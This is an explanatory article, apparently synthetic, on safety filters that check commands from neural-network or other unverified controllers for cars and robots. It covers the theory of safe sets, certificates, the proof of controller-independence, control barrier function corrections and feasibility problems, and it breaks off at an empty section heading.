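# Safety filters for black-box and neural-network controllers

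## What is a safety filter?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives, and checks each command before the machine carries it out. It lets most commands through unchanged, and changes or replaces those that could lead to a failure its designers specified in advance, such as a collision or a fall. Researchers have fitted safety filters to quadrotors, four-legged robots and cars. The filters are useful because the controller can then be something nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network or a person with a joystick.

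Some vocabulary from control theory comes first. The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what the system will do next. For a car heading straight for a wall, two numbers will do: the distance to the wall and the speed. A *command* (the literature also writes "control input" or "action") is whatever the controller can set from one moment to the next, here how hard the car accelerates or brakes. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and command into the next state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, write the rule as

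$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command, and $d_k$ a disturbance that stands for everything the model cannot predict, such as wind, a worn motor or plain modelling error. A controller reads the state, issues a command, reads the state that results, and issues the next command. This circle is the *feedback loop*, and the filter sits inside it, on the stretch between controller and machine.

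The *nominal controller* is the controller that pursues the task and proposes each command. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, notes that it may be a hand-designed control law, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or a human operator. It is a *black box* if others can read its outputs but do not know its inner workings, or have not analysed them. A trained network is usually a black box in the second sense, because anyone can inspect its weights, but reading them does not reveal what the network will do in a new situation.

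A network of this kind can perform very well and still come without any guarantee. Engineers can write down the equations of a classical controller and its machine together and prove things about the pair, but much of what a learned controller does comes from its training data. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with relying on these data. Dangerous situations are rare and expensive to record, so the data probably miss some of them, and real conditions drift away from the data after training. Testing can't easily make up for these problems. The paper cites estimates that reaching the level of assurance common in automated driving would take hundreds of millions of test miles. Some methods analyse neural-network controllers directly, but a safety filter puts the proof in a separate component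 that is simpler than the network.

### "Safe" and "not yet failed"

The designers begin with the *failure set*, the states the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states in which it has hit the wall. A state outside the failure set can still be unsafe, and the rest of the theory exists to account for this.

Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² at most and cannot steer around the wall. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2\cdot 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h). If the wall is 50 m away, the car is safe, with 10 m to spare. If the wall is 35 m away and the car is moving at the same speed, it has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Even with full braking from this moment, the car will hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

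Wabersich and colleagues make the same point with a steering error. If a car's steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car does not leave the road immediately, but it may enter a state from which leaving the road is unavoidable. A filter that intervened only when failure occurred would be too late, so it must also keep the system out of states from which failure is unavoidable.

A set of states is *controlled invariant* if some control policy (a rule that picks a command for each state) can keep the system inside the set forever, from any starting point within it. A *safe set* is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. For the car, the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance form such a set. Full braking keeps the car in this set because each metre travelled reduces both the distance to the wall and the remaining stopping distance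 by one metre.

This is the car's largest safe set, since any state outside it leads to a crash. Smaller safe sets are easy to find. For example, the set of all parked positions short of the wall is safe because the car can stay parked. Hsu and colleagues note that customers may be dissatisfied with a robot that protects itself this way. A filter built on a small safe set must interfere often, so much of the research in the field aims to find sets large enough for the nominal controller to do its job.

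While the machine is running, a filter needs a quick way to tell whether a state is in a safe set. A *safety certificate* provides one. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it as a function of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative everywhere else. For the car, distance to the wall minus stopping distance is such a function. It equals 10 in the first situation above and −5 in the second. Some filters instead use a checked plan, such as a predicted manoeuvre that ends with the car at rest. Either way, the filter doesn't have to search through every possible future, which would be too slow in a loop that runs many times a second.

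All of this depends on the car being able to brake at 5 m/s². On ice it brakes less well, so the true safe set is smaller and the certificate is wrong. According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee establishes that a particular system will not suffer a specified kind of failure under stated conditions. This is their answer to the common objection that guarantees promise "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard. Engineers of automated vehicles call the stated conditions the *operational design domain*, which may include the weather, the time of day and the type of road.

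### The parts of a filter, and one control cycle

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into three parts. A *monitor* tests whether a proposed command would leave the system in a state from which it can still be kept safe. A *fallback policy* is a reserve control policy that can keep the system safe, like full braking in the example. An *intervention rule* (they say "scheme") determines which command the machine finally receives. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists only a monitor and an intervention mechanism. This difference matters little, since a monitor has to test whether some control policy could still keep the system safe after the command, and that policy is a fallback policy even if nobody has written it as a separate program.

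Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the nominal controller is a neural network. The car is 50 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the network fails to react to the wall and outputs zero acceleration. The monitor predicts that a tenth of a second later, this command would put the car 48 m from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s and needing 40 m to stop. The command is *admissible*, meaning the certificate allows it, so the intervention rule passes it on unchanged. After the car moves, the sensors provide the new state and the cycle repeats.

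The next four cycles are the same. The car is then 40 m from the wall, and the network again proposes zero acceleration. That command would leave a gap of 38 m when the car needs 40 m to stop, so the monitor rejects it and the intervention rule sends full braking to the car. A tenth of a second later, the speed is 19.5 m/s and the gap is 38.025 m, which equals the car's stopping distance at that speed. If the network never commands braking, the filter will keep braking until the car stops at the wall.

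A real car would need a larger margin than this example allows. *Physical AI* lists what a working filter needs besides correct arithmetic: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective commands that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the computation fails. Filters are interesting for black boxes because they need no information about the network except its command, and even the bare version has this property. Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter with these parts keeps the system safe under any nominal controller, provided that the model holds and the system starts in a state the monitor accepts.

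At 40 m, the intervention rule had to apply full braking because no other command was admissible. Suppose that one cycle earlier, at 42 m, the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor rejects this too, because the car would end up just under 40 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 40.8 m. But several commands are admissible at this point, from full braking to holding the present speed, so the filter's designers have to decide which one the car receives.

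One option is to *replace* the command with that of the fallback policy. The car then brakes at 5 m/s², although the network's command was a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s². The other option is to *adjust* the command, usually by choosing the admissible command closest to it. Here that is zero acceleration, which changes the command by 2 m/s² instead of 7. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls these options "action replacement" and "action projection". The term "projection" comes from geometry, where projecting a point onto a set means finding the nearest point in the set.

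Mixtures are also possible. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors how much room the vehicle would have left if it started to brake now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter blends the policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between replacing commands and adjusting them. Replacement at the last possible moment interferes least often, but it can make the machine jerk back and forth when the nominal controller keeps driving it towards the boundary. Adjustment gives smoother motion but requires solving an optimisation problem in every cycle.

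### Where the idea came from

Several research communities arrived at this design separately. The earliest work covered here was about upgrading software in running factory and military systems, not about machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new code takes the system down.

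The Simplex architecture, as Sha later described it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, runs a complex controller that nobody can verify alongside a simple one that has been verified. The system rejects any command from the complex controller that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle. Sha also mentions a hospital pump with which patients give themselves painkillers, where the patient is the component that nobody can verify.

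Control theorists approached safety through proofs. A *barrier certificate* is a function which shows that a system following fixed equations cannot move from a given region into a forbidden one. *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions* (Wieland and Allgöwer, 2007) extended the idea to systems whose commands are still to be chosen, and introduced the term *control barrier function*. In 2014, Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada combined these functions with an optimisation problem small enough to solve in every control cycle, and applied the method to adaptive cruise control. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) developed the method in full, again with cars as the application.

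Computer scientists who work on formal verification called their version a *shield*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or, like a safety filter, check the action the learner chooses and correct it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a formal specification and a coarse model of the environment. They illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car approaching a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect a problem.

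Hsu and colleagues wrote their review because these groups used different words for related things and sometimes reinvented each other's methods. They showed that the main kinds of filter fit the scheme of monitor, fallback and intervention. Wabersich and colleagues did similar work for three methods from control theory that had developed largely separately: control barrier functions, filters that plan ahead, and reachability analysis, which computes the largest safe set numerically. Wang and colleagues later compared ways to construct the certificates on common test problems.

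Hess and colleagues approach the subject from industrial safety standards and are more reserved about how much work a filter can save its builders. Someone must still identify the hazards and specify the operating conditions before the filter has a safe set to enforce. They add that for a complicated system, proving that the set is safe can take as much effort as validating the controller.

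## Why need the filter not know how the controller works?

The proof that a filter works for every nominal controller is short, and it relies on facts about the machine instead of facts about the controller. Let $\mathcal F$ be the failure set, $\mathcal D$ the set of disturbances the designers allow for, and $\pi$ the fallback policy. Let $S$ be the set of states from which $\pi$ keeps the system out of $\mathcal F$ forever under any disturbances from $\mathcal D$. For the car and the wall, with full braking as the fallback, $S$ is the car's largest safe set.

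Hsu and colleagues describe the monitor as a function $\Delta(x,u)$ that assigns a number to each state and proposed command. It must satisfy

$$\Delta(x,u)\ge 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; x\notin\mathcal F \ \text{ and }\ f(x,u,d)\in S \ \text{ for all } d\in\mathcal D.$$

The monitor accepts a command if the number is zero or more. Acceptance means that the system has not failed and that the fallback will still work after the command. The implication runs in one direction only, so the monitor may also reject harmless commands. The intervention rule $\varphi$ turns the state and the proposed command into the applied command, and it must satisfy

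$$\Delta(x,\pi(x))\ge 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \Delta(x,\varphi(x,u))\ge 0 \ \text{ for every command } u.$$

In any state where the monitor accepts the fallback's command, the filter applies only a command that the monitor accepts. The theorem states that if the monitor accepts the fallback's command in the initial state, the filtered system never enters the failure set, for any nominal controller and any disturbances from $\mathcal D$. The proof is by induction over time steps.

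1. The monitor accepts the fallback's command at the start. The system has therefore not failed yet, and one step of the fallback leads into $S$. So the fallback is safe from the start, which means that the initial state is in $S$.
2. Suppose the system is in $S$ at step $k$. The nominal controller proposes something, and the filter applies either a command that the monitor accepts or the fallback's own. An accepted command leads into $S$ by the definition of the monitor. The fallback's command does so too, because a policy that avoids failure forever from one state also avoids it from the state that follows.
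3. The system is therefore in $S$ at every step, and $S$ contains no failures.

Step 2 assumes that the filter applies the fallback's command whenever it finds no accepted one, which the two conditions above do not quite guarantee. A cautious monitor may reject every command in some state of $S$, including the fallback's. The second condition then does not restrict the filter, which could pass on a command that leads to a crash. Adding the rule completes the proof. Filters that switch between two controllers already follow it. For filters that compute a plan in every cycle, Hsu and colleagues suggest falling back on the last plan that passed.

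The argument uses the nominal controller only as the source of $u$, which can be any command. It therefore holds whether $u$ comes from a well-trained network, a crashed program that keeps repeating one command, or an attacker who has read the filter's code and picks the worst command in every cycle. If the attacker demands full throttle the whole way, the ride will be rough, but the car will not hit the wall.

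### What the designers must supply instead

The designers need a model of the dynamics with a bound on its error, a measurement of the current state, a complete failure set and a safe starting state. They must also make sure every command passes through the filter. The car from the earlier example, which travels at 20 m/s and must start braking 40 m from the wall, shows what happens when one of these requirements is not met.

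Suppose the road is wet and the brakes manage 4 m/s² instead of 5. The car now needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The model does not have to be exact, though. If the designers had allowed for any braking strength between 4 and 5 m/s², the filter would have started to brake at 50 m and the theorem would have held, but the car would also have braked early on dry roads. Hsu and colleagues point out that a wide enough bound makes any model correct. In the extreme case, the model allows any state to follow any other, but then no state is safe and the filter is useless. Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no natural bound. Designers can describe these with a probability distribution and guarantee that the system avoids failure with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the system can then fail even if every assumption holds.

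Measurement errors have similar effects. If a range sensor reads 3 m too far, the filter brakes at 37 m and the car hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s. If the designers know that the error is never larger than this, they can subtract 3 m from each reading. The general form of the theorem replaces the state with what can be inferred about it from the measurements, and the filter has to avoid any situation in which the measurements do not rule out a failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in unmapped surroundings where nothing else moves. Its filter rejects any command after which the robot could not stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. This known free space only grows, so a stop that was possible remains possible. Adding a margin to the distance reading does not help if the reading comes from the same neural network that drives the car, since one error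 can then corrupt both the command and the check.

If an engineer switches the filter on only at 35 m, the car starts in an unsafe state and the filter can't stop it before the wall. If a cyclist is standing 10 m in front of the wall and the failure set contains only the wall, the filter brakes as designed and the car hits the cyclist at 10 m/s. The filter also fails if a second device, such as a parking assistant, can send commands straight to the engine, or if the filter's computer freezes. If the computer freezes for half a second at the 40 m mark while the car is moving at 20 m/s, the car loses 10 m of braking distance and reaches the wall at 10 m/s.

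### Unknown controllers and unknown machines

The machine can be a black box too, and this case is much harder. The filter can change the controller's command before it takes effect, but it can observe the machine's response only afterwards, when it may be too late. If nobody has tested a car's brakes, the filter can read every command from the network, but 50 m from a wall it cannot determine whether the car can stop with 10 m to spare or is already certain to crash. It needs at least a lower bound on how hard the car can brake, which has to come from physics or from data.

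Engineers can train a monitor by trial and error even with only a simulator whose equations they cannot see. Hsu and colleagues review several such methods and warn that filters built on these networks have no guarantees. An unverified fallback is easier to handle. If the dynamics are known, the filter can simulate the fallback before it accepts each command. *Black-box Simplex*, a variant of Sha's architecture, does this and so needs no verified controller.

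### Proving the network safe in advance

"Certifying" a neural-network controller can also mean proving, before deployment, that one particular network keeps its machine out of the failure set, rather than checking commands as they arrive. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem for a machine with known dynamics and a network with fixed weights. The task is to show that no run from a given set of starting states enters a given set of states to avoid within a given number of time steps. Testing many runs can expose a failure but cannot prove that there is none.

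The main method is *reachability analysis*. In the simplest version, software encloses all starting states in a box, computes a second box certain to contain every state the system can reach one step later, and repeats this until the last step. If no box touches the avoid set, the proof is complete. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes are larger than the true sets and the excess can build up from step to step. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools often had large errors of this kind. Splitting a box into smaller ones and treating each separately can reduce the excess, but it multiplies the computation. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) attributes the remaining difficulty with long runs and many state variables mainly to the strong nonlinearity of neural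 networks.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares a new tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems from the 2025 round of a verification competition. The states have 2 to 12 variables, the networks have 50 to 512 hidden units, and the runs last 10 to 50 steps. The network meets its specification in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved this for six, taking between half a second and 14 minutes on each. No tool could do so for the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four.

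One of the successes is a cruise control network of 100 units that must keep a car at a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The proof covers five seconds and assumes that the car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead and that the controlled car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. It applies to a simplified model that advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it does not strictly cover what happens between steps.

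These networks are tiny by current standards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that applying formal verification directly to large pretrained models raises severe problems of scale and specification. It recommends proving properties of the smaller components around the model and adding a Simplex-style runtime layer.

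Camera images make verification harder even if the rest of the system is simple. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak studied an emergency braking system whose state, like that of the car facing the wall, consists of a distance and a speed. A second network simulates the camera images. They divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and could neither find a crash nor prove safety for 3,868 of them. Akinwande and colleagues returned to the undecided cells in *Closing the Loop*, and their experiments on image-based control took 120 hours of computing on a data-centre GPU. One of their methods doesn't analyse the network at all. It assumes that the network never brakes and checks, in microseconds, whether drag alone would stop the car in time. A safety filter can use this approach in more situations, because it can also override the network and apply the brakes itself.

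The two approaches differ most when developers retrain the network. An offline proof holds for one set of weights, so every new version needs a new proof, and the effort is hard to predict. The competition includes two networks of the same size that steer a robot past an obstacle, one trained normally and one trained to withstand manipulated inputs. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to verify the first and 106 seconds to verify the second. The safety filter's proof does not depend on the weights, so it still holds after developers retrain or replace the network. A change to the machine, such as worn brakes, can invalidate either proof.

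Once an offline proof exists, it requires no computation while the machine runs, whereas a filter adds a computation to every control cycle and has to finish it on time. The filter's designers must also find a safe set beforehand, which, like offline verification, gets harder with more state variables. According to Hsu and colleagues, the numerical method that finds the largest safe set works for no more than six continuous variables. But the designers can accept a smaller set and a simple fallback, while offline verification has to handle whatever network the training produced.

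Offline verification can also prove that the network completes its task. In the obstacle problem, the proof shows that the robot reaches its goal as well as avoiding the obstacle. The safety filter theorem does not guarantee that the car will move. Hsu and colleagues show that a *least-restrictive filter*, which overrides only commands after which no policy could guarantee safety, still allows the best safe performance, but the nominal controller has to achieve it. However, the theorem covers a run of any length from any state the monitor accepts, while the longest of CLIPPER's six proofs covers 20 seconds.

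### Failures nobody wrote down

The theorem covers only the failures that someone wrote down, as the cyclist in front of the wall illustrates, and a better filter cannot remove this limit. A filter against collisions does not stop a car from taking its passenger to the wrong town, and a hostile controller can still do any harm the designers did not list. Offline verification has the same limit because people also write its avoid set.

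Hess and colleagues explain why the list is bound to stay incomplete on a public road. Traffic produces situations that nobody foresaw at the design stage, and the car learns where the obstacles are only as it drives, through imperfect sensors. They break the rate of severe harm down into four factors:

$$R_{HB}\cdot P_{E|HB}\cdot P_{C|E}\cdot P_{S|C}.$$

The risk of severe harm depends on four factors: the rate at which hazardous behaviour occurs, the probability that it leads to a critical event, the probability that the system cannot control that event, and the probability that severe harm follows. A filter acts mainly on the third factor. It could reduce this factor to zero if the designers had complete knowledge of the possible disturbances and the machine's limits, and if the sensors were accurate. Hess and colleagues regard this as an idealisation and expect only a reduction in practice.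 The filter may not reduce this factor at all for a hazard that is missing from the failure set.

Defenders of safety filters can again reply that the guarantee is meant to hold only in the filter's operational design domain. Listing every possible failure is realistic in a fenced-off warehouse where only known vehicles move. On a city street, limiting the guarantee this way leaves the problem to whoever describes the domain. Safety standards for automated driving require the vehicle to detect when it is about to leave its domain and then reach a minimal-risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside. A filter does not detect this by itself.

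## How does a barrier certificate compute a correction?

A filter that only checks whether the next state is safe lets the car travel at 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the wall, when the car must brake with full force. A control barrier function (CBF) makes the car brake earlier and more gently by limiting how fast it may use up its safety margin. The limit tightens as the margin shrinks.

The car's certificate, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, gives this margin as $h = d - v^2/10$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. To limit the rate at which $h$ falls, the filter needs to know how a command affects that rate. The standard method assumes dynamics of the form

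$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. The term $f$ describes how the state changes under a zero command, and $g$ describes how strongly the command acts on it. According to Choi (2023), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear System Safety Control*, a lecture given at Berkeley, many mechanical systems have this form. For the car, $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=u$. The chain rule then gives

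$$\dot h = a(x) + b(x)\,u, \qquad a=\nabla h\cdot f,\quad b=\nabla h\cdot g.$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which the margin changes if the command is zero, and $b$ is the effect of each unit of command on that rate. (Papers usually write $L_fh$ and $L_gh$.) The function $h$ is a CBF if there is a constant $\alpha>0$ such that every state in the safe set has at least one available command with

$$a(x)+b(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x).$$

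If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the margin is 10 m, the margin may shrink at no more than 10 m/s. At a margin of 1 m the limit is 1 m/s, and at zero the margin must not shrink. Ames and colleagues allow any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ in place of $\alpha h$, but a constant factor is the common choice.

The proof that this keeps the system safe takes one line. If every applied command satisfies the condition, then

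$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t}h\right)=e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h+\alpha h\right)\ge 0,$$

so $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, and a margin that starts positive stays positive.

Safety alone requires less than this. Nagumo's 1942 theorem states that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when $\dot h\ge 0$ on the boundary. A filter could therefore ignore the interior and brake at the last moment. Some earlier barrier methods instead required $\dot h\ge 0$ throughout the safe set. Under that rule, the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall, because only full braking stops $h$ from falling. Ames and colleagues relaxed the rule in the interior. They proved that whenever a closed and bounded set is invariant, its $h$ satisfies the relaxed condition for some increasing function of $h$.

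### The closest admissible command

In any state, $a$, $b$ and $h$ are fixed, so the condition is linear in the command. If the command is a single number, the condition sets a limit on it. If the command has two components, a straight line divides the plane of possible commands, and everything on one side is admissible. With more components, the admissible commands form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat surface.

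The filter applies the admissible command closest to the nominal one, $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a(x)+b(x)\,u\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

This is a *quadratic program*, meaning it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. "Closest" here means closest in straight-line distance, and other measures of distance give other corrections.

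With a single constraint, the filter doesn't need a solver. If $u_{\text{nom}}$ satisfies the constraint, the best change is no change. Otherwise the answer lies on the surface of the half-space, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to the surface, in the direction of $b$. So $u=u_{\text{nom}}+\lambda b^\top$ for some number $\lambda$. Putting this into the constraint and asking for equality gives $\lambda$, and the two cases combine into

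$$u = u_{\text{nom}}+\max\left(0,\ -\frac{a+b\,u_{\text{nom}}+\alpha h}{\|b\|^2}\right)b^\top .$$

Where $b=0$, the command has no immediate effect on $h$, and the filter passes it on unchanged. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) prove in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* that the filtered command varies continuously with the state as long as the nominal command does. If a neural network's output jumps, the filtered command can jump too.

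Now suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the network proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². The margin $h$ is 10 m. Its rate of change is $\dot h=-v-\tfrac{v}{5}u=-20-4u$, so $a=-20$ and $b=-4$. With $\alpha=1$, the proposed command gives $a+b\,u_{\text{nom}}+\alpha h=-20-4+10=-14$, which falls short of zero by 14. The formula divides 14 by $b^2=16$ and multiplies by $b=-4$, which gives a correction of −3.5. The car receives −2.5 m/s², a moderate braking command. Larger values of $\alpha$ give different results in the same state:

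| $\alpha$ (per second) | Fastest permitted loss of margin | Highest admissible acceleration | Applied acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 4 | 40 m/s | +5 m/s² | +1 m/s² (unchanged) |

When a command has more than one component, the filter changes only the part that affects safety. For example, suppose a robot on a flat floor takes a velocity as its command, and $h$ is its distance to a straight wall. The robot is 1 m from the wall, $\alpha$ is 1, and the nominal controller outputs 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot slides along the wall. If its goal is straight behind the wall, the robot may instead get stuck in front of it.

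### What the choice of α trades off

For the car, the condition amounts to an upper limit on acceleration of

$$u\le -5+\frac{5\alpha h}{v}.$$

At $h=0$ the limit is −5 m/s², which is full braking, whatever the value of $\alpha$. $\alpha$ determines how the braking builds up to that limit. If the network keeps commanding +1 m/s² and $\alpha$ is 1, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² at first, at 3.9 a second later and at about 4.5 after two seconds. With $\alpha=4$, the filter leaves the network's command unchanged for about a sixth of a second, until the margin has shrunk to 6 m. The filter then overrides the command, and within another half second the car is braking at more than 4 m/s².

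As $\alpha$ grows, the filter therefore intervenes later, less often and more abruptly, and in the limit it becomes the least-restrictive filter, which overrides the network only at the last moment. Choi describes small values as more anticipative and restrictive and large values as more myopic, and adds that too small a value can leave the filter without any admissible command. This can happen with certificates for which $h$ falls in some interior states whatever the controller does, but not to the car inside its safe set, where full braking holds $h$ constant and so satisfies the condition for every $\alpha$.

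Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*, describe the parameter in almost the opposite way. They write that large values could make the program infeasible and that small values weaken the enforcement of safety. This cannot be right inside the safe set, because $h$ is positive there and a larger $\alpha$ only adds admissible commands. The description does fit states outside the safe set, where $h$ is negative and the condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least $\alpha|h|$. If a gust of wind pushes a drone slightly out of its safe set, a large $\alpha$ requires a quick return, possibly quicker than the motors can manage. The car cannot return at all. At 35 m and 20 m/s its $h$ is −5, and the condition requires 6.25 m/s² of braking with $\alpha=1$ and 10 m/s² with $\alpha=4$.

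No single value suits every situation, so some filters adjust the condition while the machine runs. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) applies this approach to adaptive cruise control and reports less conservative behaviour. However, according to Zhao and colleagues, an unsuitable update rate can leave an adaptive filter without an admissible command.

### Several constraints at once

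A robot between two walls needs a certificate for each. Each certificate restricts commands to a half-space, and a command is admissible only if it lies in both. Correcting for one wall after the other can fail, because the second correction can push the robot back towards the first wall. The quadratic program handles both walls at once if the designers add a second constraint.

With more than one constraint, the filter no longer has a simple formula. Ames and colleagues give an explicit solution for two constraints, with three cases, but with more constraints the filter usually needs a numerical solver. This is rarely an obstacle, because small quadratic programs can be solved quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related programs have controlled a human-sized walking robot and scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

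A more serious problem is that two half-spaces may have no point in common. Suppose the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid a wall ahead, but a certificate for a truck close behind limits braking to 1 m/s². The car can easily meet either condition alone, but no command meets both. The program is then *infeasible*, and the solver returns no command.

One remedy is to add a *slack variable*, the amount by which the command may violate a constraint, and to penalise it heavily in the objective. The program then always has a solution, but whenever the slack on a safety constraint is above zero, the guarantee for that constraint no longer holds. Designers can choose which constraint to relax. For example, they can let the car brake harder than the truck constraint allows, but never less than the wall constraint requires.

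In the cruise control of Ames and colleagues, the program contains a constraint that pulls the speed towards a set value and a barrier constraint that keeps a safe gap to the car in front. There is no separate nominal controller. Only the speed constraint has slack, so the program can relax the set speed but not the safe gap. In one simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another car doing 10 m/s, with a set speed of 22 m/s. The following car reaches its set speed when the gap allows and otherwise settles at the speed of the car in front.

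### When the brakes are too weak

In that simulation, the car also accelerated and braked harder than passengers find comfortable, because the program did not limit the force on the wheels. Limits on the command are easy to add, since "at most 5 m/s² of braking" is another linear constraint. However, the certificate may require a larger command than the limits allow.

The cruise control used a common rule of thumb as its safety condition, a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel, or $h=d-1.8v$. If the designers use the same rule for a car facing a wall, the boundary at 20 m/s lies at 36 m. The condition on $u$ there becomes $-20-1.8u\ge0$, so the car would have to brake at 11 m/s². It can brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop and will crash. The rule is a valid certificate for this car only up to 9 m/s. Above that speed, a car at the boundary cannot keep to the rule even with full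 braking, and above 18 m/s, some states that satisfy the rule make a crash certain.

The faulty function can also make the program infeasible when the car is far from danger. At 100 m and 20 m/s the car has 60 m to spare, but with $\alpha=0.1$ the headway rule requires braking at 7.6 m/s², which the car can't do. Infeasibility is therefore a poor guide to how close the machine is to failure, since it only means that no available command satisfies this certificate's condition with this $\alpha$. The filter still needs a fallback when this happens.

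The better solution is to build the limits into the certificate, as the braking-distance function does. Ames and colleagues replaced the headway rule with two alternative functions that account for the available braking force. The simpler one describes a smaller safe set than necessary, and the more complicated one describes the largest possible set if rolling resistance is ignored. They use the same approach for lane keeping. The centre of the car must stay within 0.9 m of the middle of the lane, and the certificate subtracts the distance the car needs to stop its sideways motion from the remaining room. When the program also included limits on the command, they could no longer guarantee that the command varies smoothly.

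Zhao and colleagues trace infeasible programs to three causes: machines too weak to meet the constraints, certificates that don't fit the dynamics, and badly chosen parameters. Among the remedies, they highlight *backup control barrier functions*. A filter of this type simulates a fixed fallback policy forward from the present state and derives its constraints from the simulated path. Because the fallback stays within the limits, the program always has a solution as long as the fallback could still bring the machine to a small set already known to be safe. The filter must run this simulation in every control cycle. Wabersich and colleagues show that a small computer can handle this, citing a racing drone that computes its filter on board while a human pilot flies it at 100 km/h.

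### Constraints that the command reaches only indirectly

If the car's certificate were the distance itself, $h=d$, which is the most obvious choice, the filter would have nothing to adjust. The distance changes at a rate of $-v$, which no command can alter at that instant, so $b=0$ everywhere. The command changes the speed directly, but it changes the distance only through the speed. Control theorists say that $h$ has *relative degree* two, because they have to differentiate it twice before the command appears. Zhao and colleagues call it a common mistake to turn a geometric boundary directly into a certificate without checking the relative degree.

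*High-order control barrier functions* repair such certificates by applying the barrier condition twice. For the car, define

$$\psi=\dot h+\alpha_1h=\alpha_1d-v .$$

As long as $\psi$ stays non-negative, $h$ satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and stays non-negative too. Since $\psi$ contains the speed, the command affects its rate of change, and the filter can enforce $\dot\psi\ge-\alpha_2\psi$ with the same quadratic program. If the command appears only after three or four derivatives, the designers repeat the step. The method requires little insight into the machine, and it turns almost any smooth geometric constraint into one a filter can enforce.

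For the car, it is a speed limit proportional to the distance, $v\le\alpha_1d$. Staying at this limit requires braking at $\alpha_1v$. At 20 m/s, brakes of 5 m/s² can do this only if $\alpha_1$ is at most 0.25 per second, so the car must be at least 80 m from the wall. The braking-distance certificate needs only 40 m because it uses full braking at every speed. Ames and colleagues warned that their own construction for such constraints may no longer be valid when the commands are limited, and they called designing CBFs for this case an open question.

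### Filters that act at fixed intervals

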